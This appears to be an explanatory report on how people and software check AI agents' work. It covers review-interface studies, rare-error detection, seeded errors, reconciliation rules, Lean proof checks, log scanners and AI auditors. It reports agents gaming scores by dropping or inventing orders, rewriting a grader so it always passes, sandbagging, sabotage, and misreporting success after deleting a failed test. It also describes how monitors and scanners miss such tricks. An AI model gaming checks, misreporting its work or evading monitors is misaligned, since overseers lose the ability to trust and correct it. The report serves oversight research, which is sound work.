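*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and gives its user a log with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

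In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

In the most common aquarium error, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it guessed. This happened to six participants. Only three noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart when there were only two. The participant believed the log and didn't check the cart, which would have shown the mistake.

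In some of these failures, the participant noticed the problem but accepted it, so a detection rate means little until the overseer has decided what counts as an error. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and trusted it anyway. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation.

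In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to judge finished answers. Each answer came with a handmade summary of the agent's work in one of three formats, and participants could also open the full log.

| Format | What it contains | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
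| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

These percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each format was used with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The explanations people gave are more informative. Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows a series of sensible-looking steps, which makes it hard to see that the agent did one badly or skipped one.

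The final study tested a new interface that linked a checklist and a list of assumptions to highlighted passages in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With so few judgements, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

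Participants took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new interface and 271 seconds without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Their average confidence in wrong answers they had accepted was higher with the interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The checklist may have contributed to the missed errors. Its green ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A company that gives its clerk a checklist should therefore leave the boxes empty for her to fill in. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

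The comparison may understate the benefit of the new interface, because participants could use a browser and many redid the task. People who want a quick check in everyday work wouldn't go to that trouble.

### Four shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four shortcuts that the developers used to avoid reading all of an agent's code. The developers had good reasons to avoid it. They found the code harder to understand than their own, there was a lot of it, and they had to review it again each time the agent fixed something.

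Some developers read and corrected the agent's plan, then assumed the agent had followed it instead of checking the work itself. This fails when the agent departs from the plan, and one of the developers complained that agents go off on tangents.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to read the code. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and if the agent also writes the tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. At the invoice company, a test that the payment equals the net price plus tax would still pass if the money went to the wrong bank account.

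A third habit was to skim the names of new functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram the developer had asked it to draw. A quick look can reveal a missing component, but it will rarely expose a wrong number in the middle of a calculation. A summary or diagram can also be wrong about the code, since it comes from the agent.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked fine. This check is of limited use when the reader can't recognise a mistake. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

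Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because reviewing everything thoroughly takes too long. Their interviews show that developers take these shortcuts, but can't measure how many errors get through because of them. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look is less risky. Some checked more strictly when it mattered. One read every line of code that other systems would depend on, because colleagues needed someone who could explain exactly how it worked.

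### When the result isn't enough

In the fruit-fly analysis, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group, yet its answer fell within the permitted tolerance. Passi and Singh report that the lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent skipped the averages for individual flies and so lost the variation between them that made the task scientifically meaningful.

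Checking a single answer can't always distinguish a correct method from a shortcut. Suppose an agent is asked for the average speed of five flies but reports only the third fly's speed. If the flies move at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres per second, the agent reports 14, which is the correct average. If the third fly slows to 9 in the next recording and the others stay the same, the average is 13, but the agent reports 9.

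The invoice agent could have a similar flaw, such as always paying the largest figure on the page. That figure is usually the total, so the clerk might compare hundreds of payments with their invoices and find nothing wrong. If a supplier then starts printing the customer's spending for the year at the bottom, the agent will pay that instead. The record or a test with a made-up invoice might have exposed the rule earlier.

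An overseer should therefore check the process as well as the result in at least four situations:

- The agent will use the same method again on different material.
- The method is part of what makes the work valid, as in a scientific analysis.
- A bad method could easily produce an acceptable answer, perhaps because the tolerance is wide.
- The agent could have caused harm along the way that isn't visible in the result, such as deleting a file.

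If none of these applies, checking the result alone may be enough. For example, a one-off ledger correction that matches the invoice is right regardless of how the agent produced it.

Looking at the process doesn't help much if the reviewer only asks whether it seems reasonable, as the people who accepted wrong answers from a flowchart did. Listing the necessary steps before opening the record and then looking for each one works better, because it gives the reviewer yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent calculate an average for every fly?" One of the Microsoft participants caught an error in a similar way, by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required.

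Specialists often know quick checks of this kind. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show one rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, the researcher in Passi and Singh's study knows that something has already gone wrong in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it misses the indexing mistake that shifts every label by one video frame, because the plot still looks normal.

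### Rare errors are easier to miss

Half of the answers in the final Microsoft study were wrong, but only one in 50 of the invoice agent's payments is. That difference alone could make the clerk worse at finding errors, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later studies that found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

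Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell errors from sound work (sensitivity, *d′*) from how much evidence they want before they report an error (the criterion, *C*):

**d′ = z(s) − z(a)**

**C = −½ × [z(s) + z(a)]**

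Here *s* is the detection rate, *a* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change.

Suppose a clerk finds 93% of the errors and wrongly queries 7% of the sound invoices when half of the invoices are wrong. Her sensitivity (*d′*) is 2.95. If errors become rare and her detection rate drops to 70% with the same sensitivity, her false alarm rate falls to 0.8%. Over 10,000 invoices with a 2% error rate, she raises 611 fewer false alarms but misses 46 more errors than she would at her original rates.

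Demanding more evidence makes sense if false alarms do a lot of harm and missed errors do little. But if a false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve and a missed error takes up 590 more minutes than a caught one, demanding more evidence saves the clerk about 100 hours and loses the company about 450.

A better agent can lower the detection rate of the person checking it. Suppose a clerk inspects all 10,000 invoices that an agent processes each month. If the agent's error rate falls from 4% to 2% and her detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, she misses 80 errors a month, the same number as before. Her detection rate can fall even if she spends as long on each invoice as before and doesn't trust the agent too much.

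Some kinds of error may be far rarer than errors in general, which could make them easier to miss. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, drew on millions of searches. A clerk used to finding wrong totals might likewise overlook a fraudulent change of bank details that appears once in a thousand invoices.

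It is uncertain how large the effect is in office work, since these experiments involve spotting things in images, not comparing payments with invoices. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published. The effect was larger when participants were told after every answer whether they were right, and reviewers of an agent's work seldom get that feedback. However, Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, so there is little reason to expect expert reviewers to be less affected.

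Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses to drifting attention. An overseer could easily address both causes by letting a clerk reopen an invoice she has just approved and by keeping her sessions short.

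Telling a reviewer to slow down probably won't be enough to help them catch rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

### Planting errors to test the checker

A company can measure its clerk's detection rate with seeded errors, which are known errors that someone deliberately places among real work. If it seeds 40 errors among the invoices she inspects and she finds 28 of them, the estimate is

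**s = 28 / 40 = 70%**

With only 40 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take about 320 seeded errors, which the company could spread over many months. The company can also estimate her false alarm rate by including invoices that colleagues have already confirmed are correct and counting how many she queries.

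The company should put the seeded errors in the clerk's review list and never in the payment system. Someone else has to track them and remove any she misses, or the company could pay amounts it made up.

Seeding may also improve detection. Many countries require airports to insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and to tell screeners immediately when they find one. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched screens of letters for a rare target. Adding screens with a known target, followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. In one experiment, their detection rate rose from 68% to about 76%.

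The benefit depended on which targets were planted. In another experiment, students looked for two different letters. When only one of the letters appeared in the added screens, the students got no better at finding the other. If the company seeds only wrong totals, its clerk may get better at spotting those but not changed bank details. The company should therefore seed every kind of error it most wants to catch, including the rare and expensive ones.

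Other evidence on adding targets or test cases is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved.

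Using seeded errors as a remedy also complicates the measurement. Adding 40 wrong invoices to the clerk's usual 500 raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to about 9%, which may make her more alert. If so, the 70% describes how well she works with seeding and may not hold after the seeding stops. Planting a few errors every week would be better than testing her once a year.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. A person who invents an error may choose something obvious, while the agent's mistakes can look plausible, such as paying the tax instead of the total. Suppose the clerk finds 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones. If she finds seven real errors in her sample, the company will use the 70% rate to estimate that the sample contained 10, when it contained 14.

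The company can make the test more realistic by copying the agent's real errors, such as those that suppliers reported or that turned up in a slower second review. But somebody eventually noticed these errors, so the clerk probably catches a smaller share of the errors nobody has noticed yet.

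## Using software and AI systems as checkers

The clerk gets tired, and she misses a larger share of errors when they are rare. Software can inspect all 10,000 invoices every month and apply the same standard to each. Conventional software can catch an error only if somebody can write it down as a rule. For other errors, the company has to ask an AI model to read and judge the work.

### Rules that run on every item

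A reconciliation rule compares two sets of entries that ought to match. The invoice company could run four of them every night:

- Each invoice has exactly one payment.
- The payment equals the net price plus tax.
- The bank account is the one in the supplier's file.
- The payment is no larger than the purchase order.

The first rule finds invoices the agent skipped or paid twice. The second would have stopped the $200 payment. A rule checks every invoice instead of a sample, and it finds nearly every error of the kind it covers. If the four rules cover 120 of the month's 200 errors, the clerk only has to look for the other 80.

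A rule can miss an error if it relies on the same data as the agent. Suppose an invoice shows a single amount, $1,200, but the text reader returns $1,700 and the agent pays that. A rule that compares the payment with the text reader's figure will find no error. The purchase order is a better comparison because the agent's tools had no part in producing it.

Rules also miss tricks that nobody foresaw. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested this on a task similar to bookkeeping. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could see its score, which was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise the score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. It could do this by removing unfinished orders from the list, or by marking an order complete without citing a delivery record.

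Two rules, one for each trick, caught all 14 attempts in 60 runs and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. The rules implement the definitions that Kezendirane used to label the runs, so a high catch rate was to be expected. They caught none of 25 cases of a third trick, in which the agent raises its score by adding orders that nobody asked for and completing them. An agent that has finished two of its four orders can raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding and completing two more.

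### What a machine-checked proof settles

The strictest mechanical checks are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its software verifies every step. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-produced mathematics manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. Nobody has to search a Lean proof for a faulty step, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the one the manuscript claims.

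The two can easily differ. Lean will accept a proof that *x* equals 7 whenever *x* is both greater than 3 and less than 2, because no such number exists and anything follows from a contradiction.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a subtler case from a project that used AI agents to translate a mathematical handbook into Lean. The handbook, published by the US standards agency NIST, lists the properties of functions that scientists often use. The assumptions in one translated statement contradicted each other, so its proof established nothing, yet an AI model had compared the statement with the original and judged it faithful. An agent can also change a sign or the range of values a formula covers and still produce a provable statement.

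Their method therefore combines three checks. AI models compare the Lean statement with the original, once directly and once after another model translates the Lean back into English. A numerical check puts sample values into both sides of an equation. A vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

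Mei and Douglas tried this on 471 statements related to the handbook, of which 289 were wrong. Their published counts imply these rates:

| Checker | Wrong statements caught | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 98% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 90% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 75% | 12% |

The combination misses very few wrong statements, but it sends nearly half of the correct ones back for another look. The team accepts these false alarms because other mathematicians will build on the library. The team also assembled the test statements itself, and some of the wrong ones copy mistakes its agents had made before. On undergraduate problems from another team's collection, the combination had a smaller advantage, catching 93% of wrong statements against 87% for GPT-5.5 alone.

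Some of the flagged statements that were labeled correct may be wrong. When experts reviewed the flags on a different collection, they found 61 defective statements that had been labeled correct. Such labeling errors can distort the measured false alarm rate.

People make the hardest decisions in this process. Only a person can approve a statement that fails a check because the handbook contains a misprint. Working this way, the project covered about 1,000 entries, roughly a tenth of the handbook, in two person-months.

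### Building a scanner for agent logs

Some faults can't be expressed as a rule, such as an agent guessing when it should have looked something up. To find them, engineers use scanners, which search agent logs for a particular pattern, often by giving each log to an AI model with a question and a scoring guide. Tools for this work include Docent and Inspect Scout, an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute.

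Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, describe how they built four scanners. They were looking for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a broken tool or an answer left where the agent could find it. The procedure would suit invoices just as well:

1. They chose faults that leave evidence in a log and that a person could confirm.
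2. They wrote a scoring guide for each fault, from 0 for no evidence to 3 for a violation that changes the result.
3. Five people graded 770 logs without seeing any scanner output. Real violations were rare, so the team also created artificial ones by altering tasks and prompts.
4. They revised the scanners' instructions until the results on these logs improved.
5. They froze the scanners and ran them on new logs, then compared the results with human grades for 742 of those logs.

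Freezing the scanner matters because anyone who keeps adjusting it until it does well on one set of logs learns little about how it will do on others. The artificial violations helped with development, but Mohl and colleagues left them out of the final test.

A weakness of the final test is that the human graders could see the scanner's output. A grader who reads "no violation found" may look less carefully and overlook a violation the scanner missed, so the miss isn't counted. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which covers detectors of reward hacking in code, used a better method. A person outside the team labelled 305 logs without seeing the AI judge's labels, and disagreed with the judge on nine. In two of the nine, the judge had flagged a program for always returning the same answer, even though that answer was right for every input.

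The scanners found confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading randomly chosen logs would probably have missed. They also missed flaws, and their performance varied a lot between benchmarks, faults and models. An average can hide this kind of variation. In *HACKTRACE*, one detector with false alarms held to 1% caught 92% of shortcuts overall, but 71% on tasks where the agent could edit the tests. The invoice company should therefore measure detection separately for each type of error it cares about, such as wrong totals or changed bank details.

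The scanner's instructions should leave out unmeasured claims about the agent's reliability, because Lijo's AI reviewer largely stopped checking when it was told that errors were rare.

Some failures become visible only when someone compares several logs, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. For example, if a supplier sends the same bill twice under different numbers, each log on its own shows an agent paying an invoice correctly.

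### How well AI models read the logs

Kezendirane tested AI models as well as his two rules on the 60 order-matching runs. The models received the full log and a list of the changes each action made. They had to tell cheating from honest failure, which is hard because both can leave the score higher than the real progress justifies.

| Checker | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
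|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked two separate questions | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a checklist | 13 | 20 |

With different instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, missed less cheating only by raising more false alarms. The AUC is a common measure of how well a checker separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama reached 0.64 when asked the two separate questions, and Gemini reached 0.80 with the same instructions. Because there were only 14 cheating runs, Gemini's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93.

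Giving the models more evidence sometimes made them worse. Using the checklist, Llama flagged 10 honest failures when it had only the log and 20 when it also had the list of changes. With the same checklist, Gemini's catches fell from 10 to 6 when the list was added.

The third trick was adding extra orders. Gemini flagged none of the 25 cases, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra work. Llama, given only the log, flagged all 25 and did not flag any of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But all 25 of its explanations wrongly described the agent as having removed orders. A clerk who checked for removed orders would find none and would probably dismiss a correct flag.

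These results are better evidence of how checkers fail than of how often they fail. The results come from one artificial task and weak agents, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is far from the strongest model available.

How much of the record a checker needs depends on the kind of cheating. An agent that quietly drops an order from its list can still write a true final report, which gives a reader little evidence of the omission. Cruder cheating is easier to detect. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers agents that had permission to cheat on research tasks and did so by reading the answers or inventing a result. A review panel that saw only the agents' submissions cleared 33 of 505 such runs, or 6.5%. Reading more of the log helped reveal questionable choices, but it didn't always settle whether the method supported the scientific claim.

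Long logs are harder to check, for models as well as people. Kezendirane cites an experiment by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity (a token is a word or part of one). He also cites work by Advani on agents that wrongly claim success, in which AI judges paid attention to confident closing language and how much the agent had done but neglected what had changed.

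### The study behind the 98% figure

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* (November 2026) reported that AI models catch about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs but raise three false alarms for every two real catches. The figures come from a pilot study by Hall and Thompson (2026), *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

Hall and Thompson started with logs from METR, a research institute that tests AI models. In October 2025, METR asked people to label some of these logs for misbehaviour, then tested whether AI models could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. When they allowed 5% false alarms, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately hides what it can do.

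Both numbers should be discounted somewhat. In one of the reward-hacking cases, the agent rewrote the grading function so that it always passed and explained this in its reasoning. That was easy to catch, and every auditor caught it. Most of the sandbagging cases were staged by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting those instructions from its reasoning. People also supplied the labels, so misbehaviour that fooled both them and the AI isn't counted as a miss.

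Two strong models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have prevented the refusals. This is plausible because *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a refusal that persisted under a neutral review prompt but stopped once the word "silently" was removed. An overseer should count a refusal as an unchecked item, not a clean one.

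Detection rates are lower on harder tests. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each audited every research record twice and at least partly identified 17 of 33 acts of sabotage. They did about as well as a small group of people, whose pooled audits, three to six per record, found the same number.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

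A checker with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate sounds excellent. Suppose it reads 10,000 items, of which 1% are wrong. It flags 95 of the 100 wrong items. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 495. That makes 590 flags, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are real. In general, with *a* for the false alarm rate,

**share of flags that are real = qs / (qs + (1 − q)a)**

The same checker looks very different depending on how common errors are:

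| Items that are wrong | Items flagged | Wrong ones among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 2% | 680 | 190 | 28% |
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 509 | about 10 | 2% |

Real misbehaviour seems to be in the lower part of this range. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for actual work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as done.

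A checker that catches 98% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of clean logs would produce this ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 catches if about 3.3% of the logs contained misconduct.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The claim about estimation is too optimistic unless someone knows the false alarm rate precisely. With the rates above, 680 flags correspond to 200 wrong invoices. If the false alarm rate is really 6%, they correspond to about 90.

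### Flags first, then a random sample of the rest

The usual remedy for false alarms is to have a person review what the software flags. The clerk can inspect 500 invoices a month, so 680 flags are too many for her. Suppose the company can make the checker more selective, so that it catches 80% of errors with 1% false alarms. As before, the clerk finds 70% of the errors in the invoices she opens.

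| Checker's setting | Flags | Wrong ones among them | Errors she finds among the flags | Inspections left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 680 | 190 | 98 | 0 |
| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 258 | 160 | 112 | 242 |

The stricter setting catches fewer errors, but the clerk corrects more because she spends less time checking correct invoices. With either setting, she finds far more errors than the seven she finds in a simple random sample of 500. People tend to miss errors that are rare, and the stricter setting should reduce this tendency because most of the invoices it flags would be wrong.

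She should spend the remaining 242 inspections on a random sample of the invoices the checker passed. As with targeted inspection, the sample is meant to catch new problems. It will contain about one error in an ordinary month, but about eight if an update to the agent causes 300 new errors of a kind the checker doesn't detect. The company could mix the sample into the flagged invoices without labels so she doesn't hurry through it.

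The person in the second stage should read some of the highest-scoring logs directly, as well as confirm or reject flags. When Anthropic tested an audit on three models that it called saboteurs, its automated auditor exposed only one of them on its own. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading a selection of the logs that scored highest for worrying behaviour, rather than the auditor's summary of them.

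Auditors can also use a quick AI check to choose which logs get a more thorough one. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* reports two simulations in which a quick first pass cut the text the models processed by 82% and 86%, and the audit still caught every attack without flagging a harmless run. But the harmless runs didn't include legitimate sensitive operations, such as an authorised deletion, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

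The same work shows why an overseer has to test flagging rules on their own material. A rule that adds up small suspicions contributed eight catches and one false alarm on one set of logs, but two catches and five false alarms on another.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker

These calculations all assume that the checker's misses are unrelated to the reasons the agent went wrong. That is doubtful when both are AI models, since they may have been trained on similar text and have trouble with the same cases.

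Suppose a second AI system processes all 10,000 invoices again, and the company investigates every case where its answer differs from the agent's. Each system gets 2% wrong. If their errors are independent, both fail on the same invoice only about four times a month. But if half of each system's errors come from layouts that both systems misread in the same way, 100 wrong payments pass the comparison. The two systems then agree on 98% of invoices, up from 96% when their errors were independent, so higher agreement can be a sign of worse checking.

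In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe a pipeline of AI agents that finds experiments on people working with AI and extracts their results. Its latest run covered 420 papers. To check it, they built an audit agent on a different family of models. The agent reviewed a random sample at each stage and largely agreed with the pipeline. They warn that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because different model families may still make similar errors. They describe their human checks, which covered 30 papers per stage, as a sanity check.

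Using a checker from the same family as the worker is probably riskier, but there is little direct evidence. One hint comes from METR's investigation of an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's small team could not read all of the roughly 1,300 logs, which were often millions of tokens long, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI at a cost of roughly $400,000. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that one of these AI analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI model, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log it was reading. But nobody had another company's model read the same logs for comparison, and a persuasive log might sway any reader. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models are more lenient toward others from the same company.

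Switching to another company's model is cheap and may help, but it probably matters more that the checker has different evidence. A checker that relies on the agent's summary will repeat the mistakes in it, while one that reads the total from the supplier's original file can catch them. The company using the agent can then measure how often the two make the same mistakes by giving the checker 100 invoices that the agent got wrong and people have since corrected. If the checker repeats the agent's mistake on 40 of them, it can catch at most 60% of those errors, however well it does on errors invented for a test.

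## Estimating how many errors remain

The clerk found 7 errors in 500 invoices, an apparent error rate of 1.4%. The company divides this by her 70% detection rate to get 2%. At that rate, 200 of the month's invoices are wrong, and about 193 remain after subtracting the 7 she found.

A different random 500 could easily have given her 4 errors or 11. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value for at least 95% of samples. For 7 errors in 500, the interval runs from 0.56% to 2.9%. After dividing both ends by 0.7, the company can say only that the month contained between about 80 and 410 wrong invoices.

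The interval's width depends mainly on how many errors the clerk finds. If she inspected 2,000 invoices and found 28 errors, the estimate would still be 200, but the interval would narrow to 130 to 290. Inspecting four times as many invoices roughly halves the width. If she found no errors in 500 invoices, the month could still contain about 85 wrong ones.

These figures treat the 70% as exact. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that most of the interval methods it covers also treat a medical test's accuracy as exact. The company estimated its clerk's detection rate from 40 seeded errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 82%. Including that uncertainty widens the interval only a little, to between about 80 and 425, because the small number of errors in the sample adds far more uncertainty. If seeded errors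 are easier to spot than real ones, however, the whole interval is too low.

### When the checker also raises false alarms

Dividing by the detection rate works for the clerk because someone confirms each error before the company counts it. An AI checker's raw flags include sound invoices. With *a* again for the false alarm rate, the share of invoices it flags is

**apparent rate = q × s + (1 − q) × a**

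Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution for *q* in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

**true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)**

Specificity is the share of sound items that the checker passes, or 1 − *a*. Suppose an AI checker flags 3% of a month's 10,000 invoices, and that it catches 70% of wrong invoices but also flags 2% of sound ones. The true error rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.5%. Of the 300 flagged invoices, about 103 are wrong and 197 are sound. The checker missed about 44 other wrong invoices.

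When errors are rare, a small change in the false alarm rate changes this estimate a lot. With the same 300 flags, the estimate would be 290 wrong invoices if the rate were 1%, and zero if it were 3%. To measure the rate to within half a percentage point, the company would need to run the checker on about 3,000 invoices known to be sound, and the estimate could still be anywhere from about 75 to 220.

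The formula can give a negative number, which *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) describes as a frequent problem in surveys of COVID-19 infection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set negative results to zero. It used an AI classifier to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so any apparent rate below 3.2% became zero. But three mistakes in 94 are also compatible with a false alarm rate of 1% or 9%, so a zero from this formula is weak evidence that no pairs are similar. The study accounts for this uncertainty in its intervals, which it calculated by repeating the analysis 10,000 times with resampled papers and redrawn accuracy rates.

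It is often better to confirm the flags than to correct for them. If the clerk opens all 300 flagged invoices and finds that 103 are wrong, the false alarm rate drops out and the company can divide 103 by 0.7 to get 147. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items nobody reviewed:

**rate left = q × (1 − r) / (1 − b)**

Here *r* is the share of all errors that are in the reviewed pile, and *b* is the share of items reviewed. For the invoices, the formula gives 1.47% × 0.3 / 0.97, or 0.45%, which corresponds to the 44 errors the checker missed. Any errors the clerk overlooks among the flagged invoices are additional.

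### How well the correction works for AI judges

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to AI models that grade other models' answers. They used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they measured its accuracy on 10% of them. Its raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models tested, and the correction reduced the bias for each one. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

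With intervals that wide, people might do better to base the estimate on their own verdicts alone, without the AI judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same amount of human labour. On Chatbot Arena, direct human judging was more precise than using any of the seven AI judges they tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using. Newer judges may be accurate enough on both, but the outcomes in those tests are often split nearly evenly. If 2% of outputs contained errors, even a checker that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct outputs would not be accurate enough to improve on direct human judging.

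Measuring a checker's accuracy once and reusing the figures is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of an AI judge, Mistral Large. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same figures for the judge's accuracy on both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with an interval that ruled out any lead for Gemma.

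The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the accuracy figures. Fiedler chose this case to show a severe failure, and the correction did less damage on mathematics questions. Even so, when a company replaces its invoice agent, the checker may not be as good at catching the new agent's mistakes.

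### Combining AI verdicts with human ones

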